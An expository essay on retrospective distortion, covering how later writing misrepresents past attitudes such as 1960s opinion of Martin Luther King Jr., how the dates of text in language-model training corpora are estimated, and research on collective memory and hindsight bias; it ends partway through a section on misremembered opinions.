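# Retrospective distortion in text corpora and what language models learn about past human values

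## Two dates in every text about the past

Retrospective distortion is the gap between what people in an earlier period thought and what later writing suggests they thought. Much of the available writing about a past era was produced later, by people who knew how events had turned out and often held different values from the people they described. Historians have long had to allow for this. It now also affects large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn about the past mainly from text. Some researchers hope to use these models to stand in for people from the past. *Chronologic* (2026), which presents a benchmark that tests how well models represent the past, cites behavioural scientists who want models to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on.

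American opinion of Martin Luther King Jr. is an unusually well-measured example. In August 1966 the pollster Gallup asked Americans to rate King on a scale from −5 (very unfavourable) to +5 (very favourable); 33% rated him positively and 63% negatively. Gallup asked 1,319 adults the same question in August 2011, shortly before the dedication of a national memorial to King in Washington. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Whether King's Dream Has Been Realized* (2011) reports that 94% now rated him positively, with 69% choosing +4 or +5.

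The 1966 result was the low point of a decline. Gallup's *On King Holiday, a Split Review of Civil Rights Progress* (2008) gives the earlier ratings: 41% favourable and 37% unfavourable in May 1963, 44% and 38% in August 1964, and 45% and 46% in May 1965, after King had won the Nobel Peace Prize. By April 1987, about a year after the first national holiday in his name, three-quarters of Americans viewed him favourably, though Gallup used a different scale that time. Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023) found that 81% thought his impact on the country was positive, and the Napolitan Institute's *81% Believe King's "I Have a Dream" Speech Was Great Vision* (2025) reports that 82% viewed him favourably. These more recent surveys used different questions, so the two figures are not evidence of a decline since 2011.

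The 94% records what people in 2011 thought of King, and they may have been right about him. It does not record what they believed Americans had thought in 1966, since a respondent could choose +5 while knowing that King had been unpopular then. Distortion enters when someone takes present regard as a guide to past regard. This is an easy mistake to make because, as Gallup remarked in 2008, respect for King had become so general that the earlier rejection "may be hard to conceive of". The March on Washington, where he gave his "I Have a Dream" speech, is also admired now but was unpopular beforehand. About two weeks before the march, 71% of Americans had heard of the plan, and of those only 23% viewed it favourably.

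Every text about the past has two dates: the date of writing and the period described. Contemporaneous text is written during the period it describes, and retrospective text is written afterward. When King denounced the Vietnam War in 1967, The Washington Post wrote in an editorial that he had "diminished his usefulness to his cause". That editorial is contemporaneous text. The Los Angeles Times' *Martin Luther King Jr. fought for more than civil rights* (2017) is retrospective text about the same events. It quotes the editorial, so a single web page can contain sentences written fifty years apart.

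Gallup's own page from 2011 mixes dates less visibly. It puts the 33%, which is evidence from 1966, beside a 2011 judgement that King's opposition to the war and some Americans' resistance to further civil rights measures had likely lowered his rating. Retelling also introduces small errors. Gallup's *Martin Luther King Jr.*, another retrospective page, gives the positive rating for 1966 as 32%. Pew Research Center writes that Gallup did not ask Americans to rate King again until 2011, overlooking the 1987 poll.

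A retrospective text can still be accurate. An article in Time on myths about King, written some five decades after the events, argues that most modern tributes leave out how unpopular the movement was. A reader would learn more about 1966 from that article than from any of those tributes.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum conversation, and predicts how it continues (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers,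 called weights, to make the word that actually followed a little more probable next time. Over trillions of words, the guesses become very good.

The unit of prediction is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, training seeks the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Suppose the training text contains a hundred sentences beginning "In the 1960s most Americans saw King as", of which eighty continue with "a hero" and twenty with "a troublemaker". If nothing else distinguishes the sentences, the model minimizes its average loss by giving the two continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.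 The formula has no term for which continuation is true or when the sentences were written.

A model can still infer when a text was written from clues in its wording, such as a printed year, an old spelling or a name that has gone out of use. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on answers that used archaic names for birds. The model then also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Marks and colleagues suggest that the old names were evidence that the speaker was from the nineteenth century, and that the rest of the model's output changed to match. A model can therefore link a style to an era, but this doesn't establish whether an ordinary question about the past would trigger that link.

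Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

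Post-training matters for questions about the past in two ways. First, a base model given the first half of a letter from 1966 tends to continue it as a writer in 1966 would, whereas an assistant asked about 1966 replies as a helpful present-day character. Second, the people whose preferences shape the assistant's replies also live in the present. If they favour answers that sound fair-minded by current standards, post-training could change a model's account of past attitudes even where the model had learned those attitudes well in pre-training.

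### What "values" can mean

The word "values" covers at least three different things here, and a model could be right about one of them and wrong about another.

The most measurable sense is the attitudes people report in surveys. A survey yields a response distribution, the share of a population that chooses each answer, which is often more informative than the majority view. According to Pew Research Center, 92% of Black Americans and 35% of White Americans had a favourable opinion of King in May 1963, so "what Americans thought of King" is shorthand for both figures. Reported attitudes also depend on the exact question. In May 1964, Gallup found that 74% of Americans thought mass demonstrations hurt the cause of racial equality and 16% thought they helped. Three months later, 44% had a favourable view of King, the best-known leader of such demonstrations, so a fair number of people evidently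 liked him but doubted his method.

Researchers disagree about how firmly people hold the attitudes they express in surveys. The political scientist John Zaller, whom *More than Meets the Eye* quotes, held that people mostly have no fixed attitudes and answer with whatever is uppermost in their minds. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro replied that the opinion of a whole population, followed over a long enough time, is real and coherent and changes in predictable ways. The King ratings fit Page and Shapiro's view better. Across four polls in just over three years, the ratings moved by a few points at a time until they fell sharply in 1966, after King's first public criticism of the war and his campaign against housing discrimination in Chicago.

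In a second sense, "values" are the norms that writers state or imply. In 1967 the Washington Post stated a norm about what a civil rights leader should confine himself to. Implied norms are often more revealing, because the author wasn't thinking about recording them. In May 1964 Gallup asked about "mass demonstrations by Negroes", so a national polling company evidently considered "Negroes" a neutral word. Text written at the time is the best evidence of such norms, and for periods before opinion polling it is often nearly the only evidence of any values.

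However, written norms and private attitudes can differ even when the people concerned are alive to be asked. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* compared Americans' views on climate policies with their beliefs about other Americans' views. Between 66% and 80% supported the major policies, yet the average respondent put support below half. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Someone who described public opinion from a general impression would have mistaken the majority for a minority, and a historian who later relied on that description would repeat the mistake even though the source dated from the time.

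The remaining sense is what people would endorse if they had better information and time to weigh the arguments. Neither polls nor archives measure this directly. The rise from 33% to 94% combines people changing their minds with one generation replacing another, and the two totals cannot show how much each contributed. The two polls questioned largely different populations. Anyone old enough to answer in 1966 was past sixty in 2011, and most adults in 2011 had grown up when King was already a national hero.

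Considered judgements from the time come closer to showing reflective values. In 1967 the board of the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, voted unanimously that joining the civil rights and antiwar causes was a "serious tactical mistake", according to the Los Angeles Times. The board members were King's allies, and deliberation led them to criticise him. But they were judging tactics, so the vote doesn't show what they thought of the war. Inferences about reflective values tend to need an argument as well as evidence, and people who accept the evidence can still reject the argument.

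### From an attitude to a model's answer

Several steps separate an attitude that somebody held in 1966 from what a chatbot says about it today, and each can change how that attitude is described: what people wrote down, what survived, what later authors retold, what libraries digitised and web crawlers collected, what the model learned, and what it answers when a user asks.

Most attitudes are never written down. Many of the 63% who rated King negatively left no other record of that opinion, while editorial writers left a great deal of writing. *Chronologic* warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. Polls fill part of the gap, but only where someone thought to ask. Gallup took no rating of King in 1967 or 1968, so its series lacks the year of his best-known speech against the war and the year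 of his death, and those numbers cannot be recovered. The surviving record is narrower still, because institutions that keep archives preserve their own words better than private households do.

People who retell the past repeat only some of what survives. In 2022 the research organisation More in Common asked Americans to list the five most important events of the civil rights movement (*Americans' Memories of the Civil Rights Movement*, 2022). The most common answer, given by 28%, was King and his speech. About 1% named the 1963 bombing of the 16th Street Baptist Church in Birmingham, Alabama, and respondents seldom mentioned events in which the movement met violence or resistance. The survey measures collective memory, the picture of the past that a group shares and passes on, and people who write about the 1960s today start from much the same picture.

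The text must then reach a training set. Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, can collect only what somebody has put online, and copyright limits what people can post. King's 1963 speech is under copyright until 2038, and reprinting it requires a fee to his estate, as YouGov notes. People can publish their own commentary on the speech without this restriction. Developers then filter what they have collected, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing duplicates, harmful content and some copyright violations among the aims. A filter for harmful content could well discard ordinary newspaper prose from a period whose everyday vocabulary is now offensive, though how often this happens would have to be measured.

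The last steps are the two stages of training and the question itself. If a user asks what Americans thought of King without naming a year, the answer could describe opinion in any year. Some chatbots also search the web before replying, so their answers may depend more on the pages they retrieve than on training. An answer that overstated King's popularity in 1966 could therefore have several causes: too many tributes in the training text, too few newspapers from the 1960s, post-training that favours an agreeable tone, or a vague question. Comparing the answer with Gallup's figure would reveal the error but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one step while holding the others fixed, for instance by training a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date.

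King is also an easier case than most. Gallup, Pew and many journalists have republished the 1966 rating, so retrospective text includes the correction as well as the tributes, and models can learn the number from it. No poll measured the great majority of past attitudes, and nobody has written an article correcting the tributes.

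## When the text in training corpora was written

The claim that language models learn about the past mainly from retrospective text assumes that most of their training text is recent. Much of that text comes from the web, which is only a few decades old, but the web also contains a great deal of older writing, and web pages seldom include the date their text was written. Researchers therefore have to estimate dates, and each of their methods measures something slightly different from the date of writing.

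### Dating web pages

Many large training sets begin with Common Crawl, which collects web pages and publishes them in periodic snapshots. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an early and unusually well-documented example. Its creators filtered the April 2019 snapshot to remove text that did not look like natural English, leaving 365 million documents and about 156 billion tokens.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated when the text in C4 was written. They sampled one million of its web addresses at random and dated each by when the Internet Archive first indexed it. The archive, which has preserved web pages since 1996, had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses. Of the pages with a date, 92% came from 2011 to 2019, but a small number were ten to twenty years old at the time of the crawl.

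Most pages in C4 date from 2011 to 2019, regardless of when the undated 35% were written. If all the undated pages were written before 2011, pages from 2011 to 2019 would still make up about 60% of the corpus (0.92 × 0.65). If all the undated pages were written in 2011 or later, that share would be about 95%.

A first-indexing date can be too late or too early. The archive sometimes reaches a page many months after its creation, which makes the page look newer than it is. An owner can also rewrite a page after the archive first finds it, which makes the text look older than it is. Errors of this size hardly matter for determining whether a description of 1966 was written in 1966. Pages that reproduce old text are a more serious problem. No page can receive a date before 1996, so a sermon from 1850 posted in 2012 counts as text from 2012 or later.

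C4 contains some text older than the pages it appears on. Its largest source by tokens is Google Patents, which includes many older patents that patent offices scanned from paper and converted to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. The site supplies well under 1% of C4, so patents alone would barely change the 92% figure. Still, because that figure is based on the age of web pages, the share of recently written text must be somewhat lower.

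Another way to date a document is to read its metadata, the information stored alongside the text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora and found that the date in C4, RedPajama and several others usually shows when a document entered the dataset rather than when it was written, which would make old documents look new. For a random sample of 10,000 documents from each of those corpora, they used the earlier of that date and the Internet Archive's. As of September 2023, documents from the previous five years dominated RedPajama and OSCAR, while other corpora had a larger share from the early 2010s and before.

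Two collections of academic papers, S2ORC and peS2o, had reliable creation dates, and a noticeable fraction of their documents came from before the internet. Academic collections may reach further back than the web does, but this comparison can't show that they do. The web corpora were dated by when documents were first indexed, and those dates could not have revealed pre-internet text even if it was there.

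### Old pages in new crawls

Researchers can date a text more precisely when the same page exists in many dated versions, as with Wikipedia articles. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They searched several training sets for text resembling each article, compared every result with all the monthly versions, and assigned it to the closest one. They counted a text as a match only if the differences came to less than a fifth of its length.

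RedPajama, an open reproduction of the data behind the LLaMA model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues found in it matched versions from before 2023, and a model trained on RedPajama predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. The older versions came from web crawls, which keep collecting outdated copies of pages. Deduplication tools missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another web dataset, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other sites.

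A model can therefore lag behind the present even when its developer advertises a recent cutoff date. But the older versions date back only a few years. Version matching reached back only to 2016, and it used articles that editors change constantly, which are not typical of the web. It also dates versions rather than sentences, so a 2019 version of an article may contain paragraphs written in 2006. The finding implies an earlier average date for training text within the web era, but not that the corpora contain more text from the 1960s.

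Measurements from 2026 cover newer training sets. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared yearly slices of FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved away from that of 2013 almost every year. They then trained a separate small model on each year's text and tested it on the other years. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for a model trained on year s, the penalty for training on the wrong year is

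ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The penalty grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it was larger for models trained on an earlier year and tested on later text than for the reverse. Text from a little over a decade of the web therefore varies enough to affect how well a model predicts it.

The years in this experiment refer to when pages were crawled, not when they were written. Since each crawl also picks up older pages, the slices overlap, and writing may have changed faster than the measured drift. But part of that drift came from the crawler. The sharpest change occurred in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two sets.

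Thomas and colleagues also ran a detector for machine-written text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated share of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards, as did the frequency of phrases associated with chatbots, such as "rich tapestry". Because detectors make mistakes, these estimates are better evidence of the trend than of the exact share at any time. Text that a chatbot writes about the 1960s is retrospective, and its picture of the decade comes from what the chatbot's model had already learned.

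### The copyright gap

Digitised books have a very different spread of dates. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, which Google had begun scanning in 2006. They contain 242 billion tokens, about 44% of them English. Using the library's catalogue, Cargnelutti and colleagues counted volumes by decade across the whole scanned collection, in all languages and including the volumes they did not release:

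| Decade | Volumes |
|---|---|
| 1820s | 24,633 |
| 1850s | 48,188 |
| 1880s | 88,436 |
| 1900s | 131,338 |
| 1910s | 66,737 |
| 1920s | 22,601 |
| 1930s | 4,960 |
| 1940s | 4,349 |
| 1950s | 3,274 |
| 1960s | 2,735 |
| 1970s | 3,057 |

The rise reflects the growth of publishing in the nineteenth century, and much of the fall reflects copyright. In the United States, copyright in works of this era can last 95 years from publication. Works from 1930 became free to copy in January 2026, but works from 1966 may not until January 2062. *Chronologic* also attributes the peak in the supply of English training text in the century before 1930 to publishing practices and copyright law. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, set the cutoff for their historical text at the last day of 1930 because of the copyright rule.

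American copyright does not explain the whole curve. The count halves between the 1900s and the 1910s, although American books from both decades were already in the public domain when scanning began. Foreign copyright and the choice of which volumes to scan may have contributed.

About 32% of the collection also had no usable date, partly because Cargnelutti and colleagues left out periodicals, whose catalogue entries tend to give the years a title ran rather than the year of an issue. The table therefore gives little information about magazines and newspapers, where a reader would look for everyday opinion. Catalogues also date the edition rather than the original text, so an 1820 novel reprinted in 1905 may count as text from 1905. While building their collection, Levine and colleagues found modern documents with wrong dates in their records and old books to which an editor had later added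 an introduction or footnotes.

Correcting for these faults is unlikely to close the gap in the middle of the twentieth century. The five decades from the 1930s to the 1970s have 18,375 volumes, about a seventh of the number from the 1900s alone. Those decades include the Depression, the Second World War and the civil rights movement, and opinion polling became common during them. Researchers can therefore check a model's answers about the 1960s against surveys, but the model may have had little text from that decade to learn from. It could have had plenty of text from the 1890s, but there are no polls to check its answers about that decade.

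Other historical collections do little to fill the gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an English corpus of about 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) report in *Institutional Books* that 97.7% of those tokens come from the same Harvard volumes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similarly concentrated Polish corpus of text from before 1918, four-fifths of which comes from the Jagiellonian collection. A large historical corpus can therefore depend heavily on what one library acquired and chose to scan, as well as on whose writing survived.

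### How large a share old text could have

A rough upper bound on the share of old text comes from imagining a developer who adds an entire historical collection to a web dataset. Levine and colleagues assembled 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used it to train talkie, a period-only model, which means a model trained from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. RefinedWeb, the web dataset mentioned above, has 5 trillion tokens in its full version. If H is the historical text and W the web text, both in trillions of tokens, the historical share is

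H / (H + W) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 5) ≈ 4.9%

In a single pass through both datasets, a model would therefore train on about nineteen tokens of web text for every token from before 1931. The figure is approximate because developers split text into tokens in different ways. Old text within RefinedWeb would also slightly raise the share of pre-1931 text.

The bound holds only for a collection of this size, used once. Levine and colleagues expect that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, and one trillion would raise the share to about 17%. Developers can also raise the share by repeating a source they value. The Pile, a widely used open dataset, contains three copies of Wikipedia. The original 260 billion tokens would make up only 1.7% of a training set if its web portion were three times the size of RefinedWeb.

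Present-day models probably fall well below the bound, because it assumes that developers include everything. Some developers include part of this text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues report that the makers of K2-V2, a reasoning model, used the Harvard books as a source of long documents in a middle stage of training. They also note that standard processing tools, designed for web pages, often discard non-English text, which would remove about half of the Harvard collection.

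Word filters can also remove old books from a corpus. C4's creators dropped any document that contained even one word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues reported that the corpus had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with this filter, and 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without it. The filter removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so it disproportionately affected long documents. The discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained. A book has many thousands of words, and a single listed word would be enough to exclude it.

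Laboratories rarely disclose how much old text they train their models on. Elazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the developers of systems such as GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed little about the sources, size and contents of their training data. A year later, Cheng and colleagues attributed such secrecy to competition. Outsiders can study open datasets, but they cannot check whether commercial ones are similar.

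### Recent text is not always retrospective

These corpus studies dated web pages, article versions, crawls and library volumes, but none sorted text by the period it describes. The premise that retrospective text outnumbers contemporaneous text about a given era therefore rests only on when text was written. This support is weaker than it seems, because most recent writing is not about the past. A recipe from 2018, for example, adds to the recent share of a corpus but contains nothing about the 1850s.

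The 1850s, for example, account for about 7% of the dated Harvard volumes from before 1930. If talkie's 260 billion tokens were spread in the same way, text from the 1850s would make up roughly a third of 1% of the combined dataset in the calculation above. Web text about the 1850s would equal it in volume only if about one web token in 280 belonged to a passage on that decade. That is a large share for a single decade, and the web might not reach it. A developer who included the whole historical collection could therefore end up with more contemporaneous than retrospective text about the 1850s, even though 95% of the dataset came from the web.

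The less old text a training set contains, the less web text is needed to match it. If the developer included only a hundredth of the historical collection, one web token in about 28,000 would be enough. The premise is therefore more plausible for ordinary training sets than for the imagined one. It is most plausible for the mid-twentieth century, which talkie's collection excludes by design. Text written in the 1960s has to come from other sources, such as a newspaper's online archive or a quotation in a later article.

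A direct count seems feasible for at least one topic. Elazar and colleagues built a tool that searches whole corpora for a phrase. A researcher could use it to retrieve a few hundred passages on what Americans thought of King in the 1960s, then determine by hand when each sentence was written.

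## How later accounts change the picture of past attitudes

Dating every sentence about King would show how much of the text is retrospective, but not how the later sentences differ from those written in the 1960s. Research on collective memory describes two processes that could make them differ. Through selection, later writers mention some people and events and drop others. Through reinterpretation, they change what they say about the ones they keep, for instance by presenting an outcome as more predictable than it was. Selection can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. For example, a tribute that quotes King's speech correctly but omits his poll ratings gives a false idea of how Americans saw him at the time.

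### Memory in conversation and memory in records

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs introduced the term "collective memory" in 1925. *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (Yasseri, Gildersleve and David, 2022) explains that he thought individuals cannot remember coherently outside the groups they belong to, and that he called collective memory "what one has agreed to call the past". Later scholars in this tradition hold that a group's present needs shape what it remembers. Yasseri and colleagues quote the sociologist Barry Schwartz, who wrote that people usually commemorate something from the past, but that their motive for choosing it lies "among the concerns of the present".

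Halbwachs's thesis is hard to test as a claim about all memory, because everyone who remembers belongs to some social group. Researchers have used news archives and web traffic to test the narrower claim that attention to the past follows present events.

The Egyptologist Jan Assmann later divided collective memory according to how people pass it on. As *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) explains, everyday conversation maintains communicative memory, while texts, rites, monuments and institutions maintain cultural memory. Assmann thought communicative memory reached back eighty to a hundred years at most, or three to four generations. On that view, an opinion that nobody wrote down is lost within about a century. He also distinguished what a culture stores from what it uses, so an old book in a library basement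 is only a potential memory until somebody finds it relevant again.

In *The Birth of Collective Memories*, Graus, Odijk and de Rijke (2017) tried to observe how communicative memory becomes cultural memory, treating news and social media as the first and Wikipedia as the second. They followed 79,482 people, companies, products and other entities from their first mention online to the creation of their Wikipedia page. Entities that first appeared in the news tended to get a page sooner than those that first appeared on social media. But the study included only entities that eventually got a page, so it cannot show how many never did. News reports are also already written records, so they fit only loosely with Assmann's idea of communicative memory, which is passed on in conversation.

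### How attention fades

Cristian Candia and colleagues turned Assmann's distinction into a mathematical model in 2019. In the model, a new song, film or scientific paper starts with an amount N of attention, all of it from conversation. Let u be the attention that comes from conversation and v the attention that comes from records, with time t in years. Conversation dies away at a rate p and gives rise to new records at a rate r, while attention to records fades at a rate q:

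du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Solving these equations and adding u and v gives the total attention S:

S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

Because q is much smaller than p, attention drops steeply at first and then declines slowly for a long time. Candia and colleagues compared this curve with citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and with the online attention that songs, films and athletes from different years received in 2016 and 2017. The curve fitted the data better than the exponential and log-normal curves that earlier researchers had used.

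The model also yields a critical time, after which the slow phase dominates:

t_c = 1 / (p + r − q) × ln[(p + r)(p − q) / (rq)]

The critical time was roughly 5 to 10 years for songs, films and papers, and 15 to 30 years for the biographies of athletes. It marks the point at which the overall rate of decline has slowed to about 2q, which can come years after records become the main source of attention. With p = 0.25, r = 0.10 and q = 0.005, one of the combinations that Candia and colleagues use to illustrate the model, attention from records overtakes attention from conversation after a little over four years, but the critical time is about 15 years.

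Attention is low during the slow phase, but over decades it can easily add up to more than the initial burst. With the same values, about two-thirds of the attention a work receives in its first fifty years comes after the tenth year. Other values would give a different share.

Studies of shorter periods found the same two-phase decline on a much shorter timescale. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014. Mentions jumped at death and mostly fell back within about a month. The formula at^(−b) + c fit mentions over the following year better than Candia's formula did. Under this formula, communicative memory dropped below cultural memory after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. Igarashi and colleagues studied daily visits to Wikipedia articles about disasters,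 attacks and celebrity deaths, and put the change of phase at 10 or 11 days.

The boundary falls after two weeks in one study, ten years in another and eighty years in Assmann's theory, so these are probably different boundaries. None of these researchers observed conversations. They inferred them from the steep part of a curve, which could have other explanations. Igarashi and colleagues, for example, attribute the two phases to two groups of readers, one with a passing interest and one with a lasting interest. There is good evidence that a fast decline is followed by a slow one, but much weaker evidence that conversation causes the fast decline and that records cause the slow one.

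### What brings an old event back

Attention to an event doesn't fade smoothly, because new events remind people of old ones. In March 2015, a co-pilot deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in the Alps. Many readers then visited the Wikipedia article about American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in New York in 2001, although there was no link between the two articles.

García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues (2017), in *The memory remains*, measured this effect for air accidents by comparing page views of articles about older accidents in the week after a new accident with their usual level. Articles about the 11 largest new accidents received 7.4 million views in their first week, and articles about older accidents received an estimated 10.5 million extra views, 1.42 times as many. When pairs of articles with a direct link were excluded, the ratio was still 0.96.

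The extra attention fell sharply with the age of the older accident over the first 45 years, perhaps because fewer readers could remember it. Accidents with no deaths gained about 1,100 extra views on average, compared with about 160 for those with around 20 deaths. Accidents with more than 50 deaths also gained many views. García-Gavilanes and colleagues suggest that an accident without deaths gets a Wikipedia article only if it is remarkable in some other way, for example because it was a hijacking. Extra views also grew with the 1.23 power of earlier views, so an article with twice as many earlier views as another gained about 2.3 times as many extra views.

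The air accidents that people still look up are a poor guide to what a typical one was like. Later readers may similarly return to a period's worst crimes and greatest heroes and neglect its ordinary opinions, though a study of air accidents cannot establish that.

News archives show more directly which parts of the past writers return to. In *Studying How the Past is Remembered*, Au Yeung and Jatowt (2011) collected 2.4 million English-language news articles from 1990 to 2010 by searching for the names of 32 countries and territories. Their software found about 630,000 references to years from 1900 to 1989, or roughly one for every four articles, so it found none in most of them.

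References to a year became rarer the further back it was, falling roughly exponentially, but some years were mentioned unusually often. Articles about Poland often mentioned 1939, and those about Spain often mentioned 1975, when the dictator Francisco Franco died. References to 1945 rose in 1995 and 2005, on the fiftieth and sixtieth anniversaries of the end of the Second World War. Articles from 1998 about Japan often mentioned 1972 because Japan hosted the Winter Olympics in both years.

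Au Yeung and Jatowt also compared these recollections with news from the years themselves. They used a topic model, a program that groups words which tend to occur together, to estimate the share of coverage that each topic received. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two such sets of shares differ:

D = Σ P(z) log[P(z) / R(z)]

P(z) is the share of topic z in news from the year itself, and R(z) is its share in later articles that mention the year. If the shares are identical for every topic, D is zero. For China and Japan, the two countries with plotted results, D tended to be larger for earlier years. News from the time covered many topics, while later articles concentrated on a few. For example, later articles treated 1978 as a turning point for China after the Cultural Revolution, but news that year paid more attention to matters such as a peace treaty with Japan.

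Some of this difference could come from the data, since Au Yeung and Jatowt had only headlines and short extracts for the older news. The articles were also all in English, so they reflect what English-language journalists found important in Chinese history more than what Chinese people remember. Still, one would expect this narrowing in writing that responds to anniversaries, because journalists seldom have a reason to write about a year in which most people's attitudes did not change.

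### Hindsight in Wikipedia articles

Hindsight bias also affects how later readers see the events that selection leaves in the record. It is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal. He told different groups of participants that the British had won, that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate. Participants tended to judge the outcome they had been told as more likely than the alternatives, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

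Hindsight bias is common but usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. Knowing the outcome therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's judgements.

Wikipedia is well suited to testing whether hindsight bias gets into writing, because it saves every version of every article. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) includes studies by von der Beck, Aileen Oeberst and three other psychologists. They chose 33 events, including elections, official decisions, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event, they took three versions of the relevant German article: the last before the event, the first that reported it, and the version in place eight weeks later. Ten people rated how strongly each version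 suggested that a particular event was likely, from 1 to 5.

In most categories the ratings did not change significantly. They rose only for disasters, and only in the versions from eight weeks later. Phrases such as "it was not surprising that" remained rare throughout, so hindsight showed up in which facts the articles included and how they connected them. There were only six disasters, so one or two articles could have affected the result a good deal.

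A higher rating can also be justified, because investigators may discover faults in the eight weeks after an accident, and an accurate article would then make the accident seem more likely than the earlier version did. The researchers' next experiment avoided this problem by giving all participants the same background information. They asked 176 people to read eleven invented newspaper articles about a dam in the Pyrenees and write an encyclopedia entry about the dam, either alone or in groups of three. Some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed. Raters who did not know the conditions scored how strongly each entry suggested a disaster. Entries by writers who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for the others. Writing in a group made no difference.

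The entries also reflected their writers' own judgements, as those who thought the collapse more likely or inevitable tended to write entries that scored higher. Keeping the raters unaware of the conditions was an imperfect safeguard, because an entry that mentioned the collapse would have revealed what its writer knew.

Readers can pick up the bias from articles. In another experiment, 135 people learned about a Siberian hydroelectric plant where an accident killed 75 people in 2009. Some read only general information, some also read a short notice of the accident, and some read the Wikipedia article from eight weeks afterwards. The researchers report that the article increased hindsight bias beyond the effect of knowing about the accident. *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures* describes a related experiment with 446 participants from six countries, using the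 article on the Fukushima nuclear plant. The version from after the disaster produced more hindsight bias than the version from before it. These comparisons measure the effect of a whole article, including any new facts in it, so they cannot isolate the effect of a slanted presentation.

In a follow-up, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020) surveyed people before and after a German state election and had others rate versions of the Wikipedia article about it from before and after the result. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, but the article did not. However, this was a single election, and the earlier study had already found no bias in Wikipedia for elections, so the comparison provides little evidence about disasters.

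Wikipedia requires its editors to cite published sources and write neutrally, which may explain why it did well. Tributes, memoirs and opinion columns have no such rules. Hindsight about events can also distort the picture of past attitudes. If a disaster seems predictable in hindsight, the people who accepted the risk seem reckless, even if they had sensible reasons at the time.

### Misremembering one's own opinions

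People also revise their memories of what they used to think. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes an early study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming diplomatic trips. After the trips, participants remembered their estimates as closer to what had happened than they really were.

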